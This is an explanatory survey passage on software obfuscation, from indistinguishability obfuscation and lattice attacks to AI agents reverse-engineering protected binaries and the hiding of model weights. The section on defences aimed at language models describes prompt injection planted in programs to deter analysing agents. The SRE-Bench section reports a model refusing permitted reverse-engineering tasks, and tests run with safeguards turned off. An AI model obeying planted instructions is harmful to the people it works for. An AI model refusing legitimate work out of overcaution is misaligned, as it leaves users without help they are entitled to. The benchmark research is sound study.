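Suppose the vendor of the licence check wants to hide only the stored value, 1906. The vendor encrypts it homomorphically and publishes the ciphertext. A user can then compute an encryption of the answer, "start" or "stop", for any code *x*. To read the answer, the user needs the decryption key, which would also decrypt 1906. The vendor therefore has to let the user decrypt the result of this computation and nothing else.

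Diamond iO does this with a technique from attribute-based encryption, a kind of encryption in which a message can be decrypted only if some condition holds. The user gets an encoding of each bit *m* that enters the computation. In a simplified version with numbers instead of matrices, it is:

```
s × (B − m) + e
```

The number *s* is secret, *B* is a public number that belongs to one wire of the circuit, and *e* is a small random error. Ignore the error for now, and let *s* = 11. If two wires have *B* = 20 and *B* = 30 and both carry a 1, their encodings are 11 × 19 = 209 and 11 × 29 = 319. To compute AND, the user multiplies the first encoding by the second bit and the second encoding by 20, then adds the results:

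```
1 × 209 + 20 × 319  =  6589  =  11 × (600 − 1)
```

This encodes the answer, 1, on a wire whose public number is 20 × 30 = 600. A user who added the encodings instead would get 528, or 11 × (50 − 2), on a wire whose public number is 50. The final public number depends on which circuit the user ran, so the vendor can supply a decryption aid that works only with 600. In the real scheme, errors stop the user from dividing 209 by 19 to find *s*, and LWE is the assumption that they do.

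To multiply the encodings of two bits, the user has to know one of the bits. This does not expose 1906, because the computation uses the bits of its ciphertext, which is public. The vendor supplies the decryption key only in encoded form. Decryption multiplies the key by a ciphertext the user knows, so the user can do this on the encodings without learning the key.

Older designs also combine homomorphic and attribute-based encryption in this way, but they differ in how the user gets encodings of the input. The vendor can't publish encodings of both 0 and 1 for each input bit, because subtracting one from the other would reveal the secret. In the example, the encodings would be 220 and 209, and their difference is the secret 11. Older designs therefore produce fresh encodings inside the encrypted computation, one input bit at a time, which makes them so slow.

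In Diamond iO, the user multiplies a chain of matrices chosen according to the input bits, and the product gives the encodings for that input alone. The method comes from GGH15, the third of the multilinear maps described earlier. Buterin notes that using GGH15 to run a whole program turned out to be insecure, so Diamond iO uses it only to prepare the input.

### What Diamond iO costs and assumes

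Suegami and colleagues compare the computation needed to handle the input with that needed for the decryption that follows. For a program with *L* input bits, the ratio of the first to the second used to grow at least as fast as *L*⁵, but in Diamond iO it shrinks in proportion to 1/*L*². They estimate that handling the input is now at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster and takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total running time.

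The whole program speeds up by a much smaller factor, because decryption takes as long as before and now accounts for nearly all of the running time. Buterin calls the new running time "planetary" instead of galactic, but still infeasible. Privacy and Scaling Explorations, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, planned to demonstrate obfuscation with about 64 input bits at a conference in 2026, or at least present a concrete estimate of the resources it would need. A licence code of 64 random bits would be too long to guess casually, unlike the 14-bit and 16-bit passwords of the 2014 implementation.

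The speed requires stronger assumptions. Besides LWE, the proof needs evasive LWE, which is roughly the assumption that the matrices that convert one encoding into the next do not help an attacker who could learn nothing by using them as intended. Suegami and colleagues rely on the "private-coin" version, in which the attacker does not see the random choices behind the matrices. They also introduce a new assumption, all-product LWE, and explain why a 2019 attack based on the rank of matrices does not refute it.

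The proof also directly covers only programs whose outputs look random. The licence check nearly always outputs "stop", so it needs a further conversion, which Suegami and colleagues prove secure only in an idealised model. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) investigate whether LWE alone is enough to turn obfuscation of random-looking functions into obfuscation of all programs.

Branco and colleagues also observe that every lattice-based candidate for iO relies on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which attackers have broken. Given that history, an argument that all-product LWE withstands one known attack is weak evidence that the assumption is secure. By contrast, the pairing assumption in the 2020 construction had been in use for more than fifteen years.

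### Shuffling reversible circuits

In *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues take an approach that looks much more like the code scrambling of the 1990s. They repeatedly replace a few gates of a circuit with different gates that do the same thing, and hope that enough replacements will hide the original structure.

They first make the circuit reversible, so that each step can run backwards. An ordinary AND gate turns 00, 01 and 10 all into 0, which loses information. A reversible gate keeps all its wires and flips at most one of them, depending on the values of two others. Applying the same gate twice restores the original values. For example, the following two sequences have the same effect on three wires *a*, *b* and *c*:

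```
before:             after:
b = b XOR a         c = c XOR b
c = c XOR b         b = b XOR a
                    c = c XOR a
```

Both sequences leave *a* unchanged, change *b* to *b* XOR *a*, and change *c* to *c* XOR *b* XOR *a*. An obfuscator could replace the left sequence with the right one, then replace groups containing both new gates and their neighbours, and so on.

Reversible circuits need helper wires that start at 0. An attacker could start them at 1 instead and make the circuit compute something its designer never intended. Canetti and colleagues therefore modify the circuit so that it changes nothing unless the helper wires start at 0.

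Simple replacement does not hide much. Most pairs of gates in a large circuit act on different wires, so swapping them does not change the result, and an attacker can undo all such swaps by sorting the gates into a standard order. There are few replacements as short as the originals, and longer ones leave clusters of redundant gates that an attacker can find and shorten.

Canetti and colleagues propose two stages to deal with this. An "inflationary" stage adds redundant gates by replacing small groups of gates with slightly longer ones. A "kneading" stage then replaces larger groups with others of equal size, which spreads the redundancy until no small part of the circuit looks wasteful. The final circuit's size is proportional to the original size times the security parameter, which is tiny compared with λ¹⁰.

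No process of this kind can connect every pair of equivalent circuits by a reasonably short chain of replacements. Such a chain would be a short proof that the circuits are equivalent, and most theorists believe that some equivalent circuits have no such proof. Local mixing can therefore be secure only if attackers cannot tell which of the many equivalent circuits the process can reach.

### The split-circuit assumption

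Canetti and colleagues use the mixing process only on random circuits of limited length, for which they consider security easier to achieve. They then build an obfuscator for all circuits in three steps:

1. Obfuscate a random circuit twice, and join one copy to the reverse of the other. The result does nothing, but this should be hard to see.
2. Generate such do-nothing circuits until one begins with a gate from the original program, and remove that gate. Since each gate undoes itself, the remaining gates have the same effect as the one removed.
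3. Replace every gate of the program in this way, join the pieces, and obfuscate again around each join.

They prove that this gives iO if the mixing process works on random circuits and a new assumption holds. The assumption, split-circuit pseudorandomness, concerns a circuit *C* that someone cuts into two parts, *C*₁ and *C*₂. Let *R* be a random circuit, and choose two long circuits at random from all those of a given length that compute the following:

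```
left circuit:    C1, then R
right circuit:   R in reverse, then C2
```

When joined, they compute *C* because *R* and its reverse cancel. Under the assumption, no efficient attacker can distinguish the joined circuit from a single random circuit of the same length that computes *C*. In other words, a long enough random circuit for *C* should not reveal what any part of it does.

This builds on a conjecture, implicit in a 1996 paper by Timothy Gowers, that a random reversible circuit of moderate length computes a function that looks random. Mathematicians have proved weaker versions, such as that with roughly *n* × *t* gates on *n* wires, the outputs on any *t* inputs look almost random. These results apply to an observer who sees only inputs and outputs, but the buyer of an obfuscated program also sees the gates.

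Canetti and colleagues warn that their assumption may be impossible to refute efficiently, even if it is false. Testing it would require random samples of the circuits it describes, and nobody knows how to generate them. There is also no practical way to confirm that a given circuit does nothing. Attackers can still test the mixing process, which Canetti and colleagues describe as an exploration whose analysis is far from rigorous.

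### A $10,000 challenge

In November 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, Phantom Zone and 0xPARC offered $10,000 to anyone who could undo their implementation of local mixing. They had generated a random circuit with 64 input bits and 1,024 gates, then obfuscated it, which increased it to more than 200,000 gates. To win, an attacker had to find an equivalent circuit with at most 1,024 gates.

A programmer called Killari did so within three months and described the attack in *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* (Killari, 2025). The attack used peephole optimisation, a compiler technique that improves a program by looking at a few instructions at a time. Killari built a table of more than a gigabyte, covering everything that up to three gates can do to four variables. The attack program took short stretches of the circuit, computed what each one did, and looked up the shortest equivalent in the table.

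This alone more than halved the circuit. Killari then swapped neighbouring gates at random where their order did not matter, which brought related gates together. Another addition found groups of five to eight variables in which one was unnecessary, so the table could handle them too. The circuit shrank to 1,023 gates and later to fewer than 800, so even the original random circuit was larger than necessary.

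The attack exploited redundancy confined to small groups of gates, which kneading is supposed to remove. The organisers acknowledged that a bug had made the challenge easier and started on a new version. Killari noted that, according to Canetti and colleagues, a correct implementation should withstand such attacks. The break is therefore stronger evidence against that implementation than against the idea. However, someone at the launch had asked whether this type of attack would work and was told it would not.

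### Ad hoc obfuscation or a young hash function?

In *Obfuscation (Part III)*, Buterin (2026) compares local mixing with how cryptographers developed hash functions and ordinary ciphers. Nobody has reduced the security of AES or SHA-256 to a famous mathematical problem. People trust them because designers published their methods, others attacked them for decades, and the surviving designs incorporated what everyone had learned. Buterin describes local mixing as a risky bet that people can repeat this process for obfuscation in a few years, with AI doing much of the attacking and slower programs accepted as a tradeoff.

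White-box cryptography is a counterexample. Its designers also published, attacked and repaired their schemes, yet attackers broke every published design for a standard cipher. Attempts to hide information in quantum circuits have also mostly failed. Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* that several groups scrambled quantum circuits to hide a particular output, and that attackers recovered it efficiently in most cases. Gheorghiu and colleagues nonetheless adapt local mixing to quantum circuits, as a framework for others to fill in and attack.

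A hash function is also easier to design than an obfuscator, because the designer can choose any function that looks random, while an obfuscator has to preserve the function it receives, however simple. Local mixing is meant to reduce this difference by applying the mixing process only to random circuits.

Local mixing is less ad hoc than flattening or white-box AES, because it has a definition of security, a stated assumption and a proof that connects them. But the only evidence that its central mixing step is secure is that the attacks its designers considered failed. Similar evidence for hash functions became convincing only after many years of public attacks, and the first public attack on local mixing succeeded.

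### A quantum attack on structured lattices

Diamond iO depends on lattice problems, which were put to a large test on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. Its unreleased Claude models had found the results. The most prominent paper gives a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices.

In plain LWE, the coefficients of the equations are all random. With 1,000 secret numbers and 1,000 equations, there are a million of them. Ring-LWE saves space by choosing only 1,000 at random and deriving the others by shifting them and changing some signs. With four secrets, the row 3, 1, 4, 2 might become −2, 3, 1, 4. Module-LWE builds its equations from several such blocks. These versions are much faster, but an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern. Cryptographers call lattices with such a pattern structured and those of plain LWE unstructured.

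ML-KEM and ML-DSA, encryption and signature standards meant to withstand quantum computers, use Module-LWE. The new algorithm solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the key size but far more slowly than an exponential. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the main claims also have a formal version in the proof checker Lean.

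At the key sizes people use, the algorithm is much slower than existing attacks. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, estimated that using it to break today's standards would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. The group expects others to improve the attack. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that cryptography had entered a period of "enormous volatility".

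Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a similar assessment from the review group. Anthropic had found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured.

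### Which obfuscators depend on structured lattices

The main candidates differ in their exposure to this attack. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Circular Security* (Gay and Pass) relies on plain LWE and the conjecture about leaked errors that Hopkins and colleagues refuted in its original form. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) relies on NTRU, a structured lattice problem. *Obfuscation Using Tensor Products* (Gentry, Jutla and Kane, 2018) hides a matrix program with algebra over a finite field and uses no lattices or noisy encodings.

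| Candidate | Main assumptions | Lattices |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021 | pairings, LPN, local generator | none |
| Gay and Pass | LWE, circular security | unstructured |
| Diamond iO | LWE, evasive LWE, all-product LWE | unstructured |
| Cini and colleagues | NTRU, equivocal LWE | structured |
| Local mixing | split-circuit pseudorandomness, security of mixing | none |
| Tensor products | hardness of certain algebraic problems | none |

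An impractical attack matters more for obfuscation proofs than for ML-KEM. Gay and Pass's proof, like the 2020 one, needs its assumptions to hold with almost exponential security. A quasi-polynomial algorithm rules out that level of security for the structured problems it solves, at least against quantum attackers, even if nobody can ever run it on a real key.

The result also makes it harder to speed up obfuscators that now use plain LWE, since the usual way to make a lattice scheme faster is to add structure. Fully homomorphic encryption already faces this trade-off. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin pointed out that the attack affects the problems behind the efficient schemes BFV and CKKS but not the one behind GSW, which is very slow. He called for backups that do not use lattices, such as local mixing and tensor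 products. He would accept an obfuscated program of about a gigabyte if its inputs and outputs stay small.

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also made unpublished cryptographic advances, separate from the four papers. On December 2 US agencies urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, and the next day Google and Mozilla announced that they would migrate away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Pairings also use elliptic curves, but outside researchers cannot tell whether the unpublished findings affect pairings or any other assumption behind iO.

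## 2025 and 2026: AI agents as reverse engineers

AI models also threaten ad hoc obfuscation, and an attacker can rent an ordinary commercial model to break it. Older automatic tools each did one job, such as simplifying a trace or fitting a formula to samples, and a human analyst had to choose among them and interpret the results. An AI agent, which is a language model that operates other software in a loop, can do much of the analyst's work. It runs a decompiler or debugger, reads the output, and uses it to choose the next command.

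An agent given the licence check might decompile it and guess from the multiplication and the remainder that the program tests a formula. It could write a short script that tries every four-digit code, and enter 4821 to confirm the answer. If the guess is wrong, the agent tries another. Human analysts work in much the same way, but ad hoc obfuscation relies on the fact that they get tired and their time is expensive.

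### Early tests

In April 2026, *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* introduced *BinDeobfBench*, which tests models without tools. A model receives decompiled code from an obfuscated program and has to write a cleaner version. The test uses six transformations, including flattening, opaque predicates and mixed Boolean-arithmetic, in all 63 possible combinations.

The models tested were already old, and they made code easier to read but no closer in meaning to the original program. On code padded with branches that never run, DeepSeek-R1 cut the estimated effort of reading by almost two thirds. But its version scored 69% for similarity of meaning, slightly below the obfuscated code's 71%.

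The same month, *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could run programs and write scripts. Each of the 432 challenges works like the licence check. The program encrypts the user's input with a hidden key and compares the result with a stored value, and the agent has to find the input that matches. Chen and colleagues wrote their own versions of 48 ciphers, hid the key in three ways and compiled each program at three levels of difficulty. An agent could earn up to 25 points for each of four tasks: naming the cipher, finding the key, rewriting the program and finding the input.

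The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 64 points out of 100 and found the input in 59% of the challenges, taking the best of three attempts. Three human experts attempted only 48 programs, all at the hardest level. They averaged 92 points and found 90% of the inputs, while GPT-5.4 averaged 48 points and found 40% on the same programs.

Better agent software helped somewhat. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, its score on the hardest programs rose from 48 to 63, but it still failed to find the input for almost half of them. They concluded that the agent software they had built was not the main limit on performance. On one cipher, both versions of the agent identified the same part of the code as a likely source of error. The Codex version added print statements to its script, compared the intermediate values with the decompiled program, and fixed the error in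 a few rounds.

Two older symbolic execution tools timed out after an hour on every case in CREBench. An agent can avoid much of their work by recognising a known cipher and writing the decryption program from memory. This shortcut also causes mistakes, and GPT-5.4-mini wrongly identified a cipher as AES 306 times.

### Claude Opus 4.6 against Tigress

CREBench left out professional obfuscators. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes an April 2026 test that used one, Tigress. The researchers took a small program that scrambles an eight-character password in four rounds and compares the result with a stored value. They obfuscated the program in 21 ways and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password. The model could use a decompiler and write scripts, but could not run the program. A second copy of the model stopped any attempt that seemed stuck.

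Two attempts hung for technical reasons. Of the other 20, including one on the unprotected program, the model solved eight. These are some of the results:

| Protection | Password found | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | $0.43 | 2 minutes |
| Disguised arithmetic | yes | $0.47 | 2 minutes |
| Flattening | yes | $1.27 | 7 minutes |
| Flattening and disguised arithmetic | yes | $1.47 | 8 minutes |
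| Virtual machine | yes | $6.00 | 25 minutes |
| Virtual machine and disguised arithmetic | yes | $3.85 | 19 minutes |
| Machine code generated during the run | no | $5.90 | 32 minutes |
| Virtual machine and hidden constants | no | about $5 | stopped |
| Two nested virtual machines | no | about $6 | stopped |

The model failed on all seven of the heaviest combinations, though it recovered part of the answer for one. The researchers then applied Tigress's strongest settings to six of the programs it had solved. It solved them all again, but breaking flattening combined with disguised arithmetic now cost $6.60 and took 35 minutes. They think this combination did well because flattening produces enormous functions, whereas the handlers in a Tigress virtual machine stay small and easy to analyse.

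The agents' failures are weaker evidence that obfuscation works than they seem, because an attacker with white-box access can run the program. Salwan and colleagues had already removed nested virtual machines by recording runs, and an agent could use the same method. Generating machine code at run time had also stopped their tool, so that defence has a better record than nested virtual machines.

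### SRE-Bench

The programs in these tests were small. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, August 2026) introduced SRE-Bench, which uses 19 private programs averaging about 16,900 lines. They include games, file compressors, network software, firmware and imitation malware. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing them from scratch so that no model could have seen the source code in training.

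The program's size and secrecy both mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved every version of a new 1,100-line compressor, and every version of a well-known public one with about 200 changed lines, for less than $3 each. On the full-size private compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight versions at about $31 each, and GPT-5.5 solved three.

The researchers compiled the programs in different ways to produce 262 binaries, about half of which they protected with combinations of 44 anti-analysis measures. Each binary has six tasks. In a game, for example, the agent must trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. For a compressor, it must write the matching decompressor and use it to recover six archives.

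The protection is designed to prevent the simplest attack on the licence check, which is to overwrite the jump after a comparison. An ordinary debugger test ends in such a jump. The protected program instead mixes the test's result into the key that decrypts its next page of code. If a debugger is attached, the key is wrong and the program fails, but there is no jump to overwrite. Some versions decrypt only a few pages at a time, and some get a key from a licence server for each run.

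Spence and colleagues do not claim that this protection is unbreakable. Their virtual machine runs only the loader, which decrypts the program. The results are therefore better evidence about encrypted programs than about products like VMProtect, which virtualise the sensitive code itself.

### Why the scores differ

When SRE-Bench first appeared, the best model was GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed 61.4% of the tasks and solved 31.5% of the binaries completely, according to a summary by Columbia University's DAPLab. The updated paper gives much higher figures for newer models, and a second figure for GPT-5.6 Sol:

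| Model | Test conditions | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 31.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | unrestricted | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | public | 82.3% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | unrestricted | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | unrestricted | 82.1% | 98.1% |

In the public test, every model used the same simple agent software, kept its safeguards against hacking, and had to stop after 500 steps or six hours. The unrestricted figures come from internal tests that used each company's own agent software, with safeguards off and no spending limit. For GPT-6 Astra, these are the figures OpenAI published in September. The public percentages leave out runs that produced nothing to grade. The leaderboard in Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) counts those runs as failures, which would reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's 31.5% to 30.5%.

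This choice matters much more for GPT-6 Astra, which often refused the tasks on safety grounds. It produced gradable results for only 181 of the 262 binaries and solved 149, which is 57% of the full set. A paying customer therefore gets much less help than one would expect from the 88%. An attacker can avoid a company's refusals by using an open-weight model, but the best of these in the public test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved only two binaries.

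The 99.2% is the share of cases in which at least one of four attempts was right, and someone still has to work out which one. That can be hard when the goal is to understand a program, but an attacker who wants a licence code can just try all four.

Much of the improvement comes from letting the model work longer. In the unrestricted test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of the binaries in one attempt at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum effort, where it wrote about eight times as much text. GPT-6 Astra solved 72.2% at medium effort while writing only slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol did at the same setting.

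### What the protection was worth

In April 2026, *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* still predicted that agents would fail on obfuscated commercial software. This was right for most models in the public SRE-Bench test. Protection reduced Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 tasks out of six to 0.32 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50, but it reduced GPT-6 Astra's by only 0.10.

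Removing function and variable names, which had hindered the students in Ceccato's experiments, produced a similar pattern. It lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's.

The protection raised GPT-6 Astra's cost per completed task from $2.15 to $3.18. At those rates, the 27,000 lines of protection code would add about $6 to the cost of completing all six tasks, raising it from about $13 to about $19. The same calculation gives an increase of about $95 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

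### How agents read a program

A later paper, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), compared agents with people on the same two small programs, which neither group could run. It scored their written explanations out of seven points, and GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 came within one point of the best human analysts. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without a company's permission.

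People reading the code followed the program's structure and kept returning to functions they had already examined, while the best agents jumped around, fetched large amounts of code and rarely looked at anything twice.

This works only while the code fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Doria and colleagues compared the sizes of 4,000 real programs with a window of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read). Even after decompilation, between 1.9% and 39.1% of the programs were too large, depending on the group. Disassembled code takes up about twice as much space as decompiled code. Agents can handle larger programs by reading selectively and keeping notes, but an obfuscator can make it harder to select what to read.

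### Defences aimed at language models

Elastic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three such obfuscators in a week-long project. They gave each version to another copy of the model, read its reasoning to see what had exposed the program, and had the weakness fixed.

The first obfuscator exhausts the agent's budget. It wraps the password program in 100,000 layers of encryption, each of which contains part of the key to the next. A computer decrypts them all in about 55 milliseconds. The agent could not run the program, so it wrote its own slow version of the decryption and reached the researchers' $10 limit after 56 minutes. An agent that can run the program in a sandbox, as the SRE-Bench agents could, would not have this problem. Elastic's researchers expect the advantage to be short-lived.

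The second exploits the model's tendency to accept an easy answer. The program looks like an ordinary encryption tool but hides its password check in an altered copy of a public library. The model found the check in the first six versions but not in the seventh, even after the researchers told it that something was hidden. They doubted that this version would withstand a skilled person for five minutes. The trick also suits malware better than commercial software, because an attacker already knows that a paid program contains a licence check.

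The third fills the model's context window by dividing the password check into 20 pieces and scattering them among 3,000 similar functions. In the first version, every function ended with the same instructions, so the model found the links between the pieces with one search and recovered the password in under 12 minutes, for $2.56. The second version used 11 different endings and added 91 useless steps to the path. The model gave a wrong answer after 46 minutes, at a cost of $8.83.

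Defenders have also tried prompt injection, in which they plant text in a program in the hope that the agent will treat it as an instruction. None of Elastic's attempts worked on Opus 4.6. Spence and colleagues planted polite requests not to analyse the program, which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 immediately identified as harmless. In one case, the request helped an agent find the protected code. Some agents remain vulnerable. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Crawford and McClure, 2026) demonstrates ways to detect planted text in a decompiler's output, even when the text is disguised.

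*Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) found no broad comparison of these defences, so it is hard to say which works best. But those that work by exhausting an attacker's budget get weaker whenever models become cheaper. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, breaking into a simulated company network cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test covered hacking, not reverse engineering, but cheaper models would probably weaken these defences in the same way.

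An attacker whose agent fails today can also keep the file and try again with the next model, because the vendor cannot change a copy it has already sold. A defence that stops only current models is therefore a poor way to protect a secret that must be kept for a long time.

### When labour is cheap

In November 2026, researchers at the security company Intezer used agents to rebuild the source code of the messaging program Slack and Apple's file manager, Finder. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) reports that the rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the researchers to add text completion. The agents could not download Slack's server, so they wrote a compatible one by watching the real program's network traffic and reading its documentation. The rebuilt Finder still had gaps.

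Many vendors have relied on compilation alone to keep their source code private, because reconstructing half a million functions by hand would cost more than writing a rival product. Intezer's project suggests that compilation alone no longer offers much protection, though the researchers did not publish how long the work took or what it cost. They advise vendors to use obfuscation, which they say still makes reconstruction harder for agents.

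However, obfuscation has the same economic weakness. It protects a program by making an attacker do more work, so its value depends on how much that work costs. For years, very few people cracked Denuvo. If agents could do the same job, the number of cracked games would depend on how much pirates were willing to spend. SRE-Bench does not show that they can, because the programs it tests are far smaller than a modern game and use different protection from Denuvo's.

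Agents help vendors too, as Elastic's three obfuscators show. A vendor could have an agent write a new obfuscator for every release, so that attackers could not reuse their earlier work. But attackers would also have agents to study each new design, and one success would expose every copy of that release.

### Malware analysis

The same agents help defenders read malware, whose authors obfuscate it for the same reasons. Intezer's agents also rebuilt a backdoor from a family that Cisco's researchers attribute to the hacking group Turla, producing about 3,100 lines of readable source code. When compiled, the code was 92.8% similar in structure to the original.

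In SRE-Bench's malware tasks, an agent has to write a tool that removes an infection without damaging the user's files. GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.72 out of 6 on the runs that produced a result, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.06.

Finding malware is a different problem from understanding a known sample. HackerNoon's *Claude Can Code. Can It Detect Backdoors in Binaries?* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 found fairly obvious backdoors in small and medium-sized programs only 49% of the time. Most of the models tested also raised many false alarms about clean programs.

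Defenders also have to examine far more programs than a pirate does. Spence and colleagues cite an estimate of 732,000 new malicious samples a day. Opus 4.6's success against a single virtual machine cost $6, and at that price analysing every sample would cost about $4.4 million a day. Elastic's researchers therefore think obfuscation still works against automated mass analysis, even when an agent could break any one sample. An analyst investigating one serious intrusion or a pirate who wants one valuable program can easily afford $6.

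## 2021 to 2026: AI models shipped with disguised weights

Companies also ship AI models to machines they do not control. Many phone apps contain one, for example to read bank cards or to check that a live person is in front of the camera. The code that runs the model is usually ordinary and often public. The owner wants to hide the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A thief can use copied weights without understanding them, and so gets the benefit of the training without paying for it.

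### Models inside phone apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. In 602 of those, or 41%, the model was not encrypted, so anyone could copy it out of the installation package. Of the Google Play apps with models, only 26% encrypted them.

Encryption often failed too, because the phone has to decrypt the model to run it. Sun and colleagues built a simple tool that monitors an app's memory and copies each large block just before the app releases it. They got the model running in 29 of the protected apps they tried, and extracted it from 18. Developers license the same models from a few suppliers, so the extracted models were in use in 347 apps. Extraction failed in the other 11 because of the tool's limits, and a more skilled attacker would probably have done better.

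Extra layers of encryption made little difference. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into a single file and encrypted that too, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of the model's input features. The researchers intercepted the decryption and read the list.

One supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that let an app run its models offline, so a thief could save a lot of money. A stolen model can also be a security problem, because someone with a copy of a face-checking model can search in private for images that fool it. One such model was in 81 apps. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors and heard back from five, two of which had no practical way to protect their models.

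In August 2021, someone extracted NeuralHash, an Apple model that turns an image into a number. Apple had just announced a system that would use NeuralHash to check users' photos for known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to iCloud. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary*, slightly cropping or resizing an image should not change its number.

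A forum post by iHorseHead, in *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, describes in the first person how Apple's NeuralHash model was extracted. The model was already in iOS 14.3, "hidden under obfuscated class names", and the poster exported it and rebuilt the whole algorithm in Python. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* credits the work to Asuhariet Ygvar, apparently a pseudonym. Renaming classes, one of the layout transformations in the 1997 taxonomy, leaves the model itself unchanged.

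Within hours someone had produced two different images with the same number. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one (Tsai 2021, *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*). *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier 2021) relayed early tests in which the model tolerated resizing but not cropping. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues 2021) then showed that slight changes to an image could force a match or prevent one. Some of its methods use the model's gradients, which describe how the output responds to each small change in the input. Anyone who has the weights can compute them. Educated Guesswork thought the collision was unsurprising and changed little about the system's security.

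Some developers disguise the model file as well. Tencent's NCNN software can strip all the text from a model, and Xiaomi's Mace can convert one to C++ code. ModelObfuscator, a research tool from 2023, renames a model's layers, moves its weights into the app's code and adds layers that do not change the result. These measures make a model harder to understand, but Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker can reuse a model without understanding it, as in code lifting.

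### Sharing the work with an untrusted chip

Later designs keep a secret in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of many processors whose memory is meant to be closed to the device's owner and even to the operating system. A vendor could run the entire model there, but TEEs on ordinary processors are slow and often have only about 128 megabytes of protected memory, while a large language model needs gigabytes. Some graphics chips have their own protected memory, but most devices do not have such a chip.

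Researchers therefore split the work between the TEE and a graphics chip. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying inputs by large grids of weights, which graphics chips do very quickly. The TEE gives the chip a disguised version of the weights, the chip multiplies, and the TEE corrects the result. The TEE also does the small steps between multiplications.

A layer with two columns of two weights is enough to show how this works. The company starts from a public model and trains it further on private data, which is called fine-tuning and changes the weights slightly. It then disguises the private columns by multiplying the first by 5 and the second by 2, and swapping them:

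```
public columns:     (1, 0)      (3, 4)
private columns:    (1, 0.1)    (3, 4.2)
released columns:   (6, 8.4)    (5, 0.5)
```

Suppose the input is (2, 1). The chip multiplies it by each released column and gets 2 × 6 + 1 × 8.4 = 20.4 and 2 × 5 + 1 × 0.5 = 10.5. The TEE swaps these results back and divides them by 5 and 2, which gives 2.1 and 10.2, the same answers the private columns would have given. Real designs also disguise the input, by separate means.

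The device's owner can see everything the graphics chip processes. According to *MirageNet* (2026), these disguised weights are meant to give an attacker no help, so that the attacker would have to copy the model through its outputs, as with a model on a server.

### Why the disguise has to be cheap

The company could easily hide the weights very well by adding a random number to each one and keeping those numbers in the TEE. But to correct the graphics chip's answer, the TEE would have to multiply the input by the whole grid of random numbers. That is as much work as the original multiplication, so using the graphics chip would save the TEE no work.

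The correction therefore has to take much less computation than the multiplication. For a grid of 768 columns with 768 weights each, a typical size in small language models, applying the grid to one input takes 589,824 multiplications. Undoing a rescaling of the columns takes only 768 divisions, and restoring their order takes no arithmetic.

Giving the multiplications to the graphics chip saves a lot of time, even when the weights are disguised. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, timed GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on a computer with an Intel TEE. Running the model entirely inside the TEE took 23.3 seconds per input. With the multiplications on the graphics chip, it took 4.3 seconds without disguised weights and between 4.4 and 6.4 seconds with the disguises they timed.

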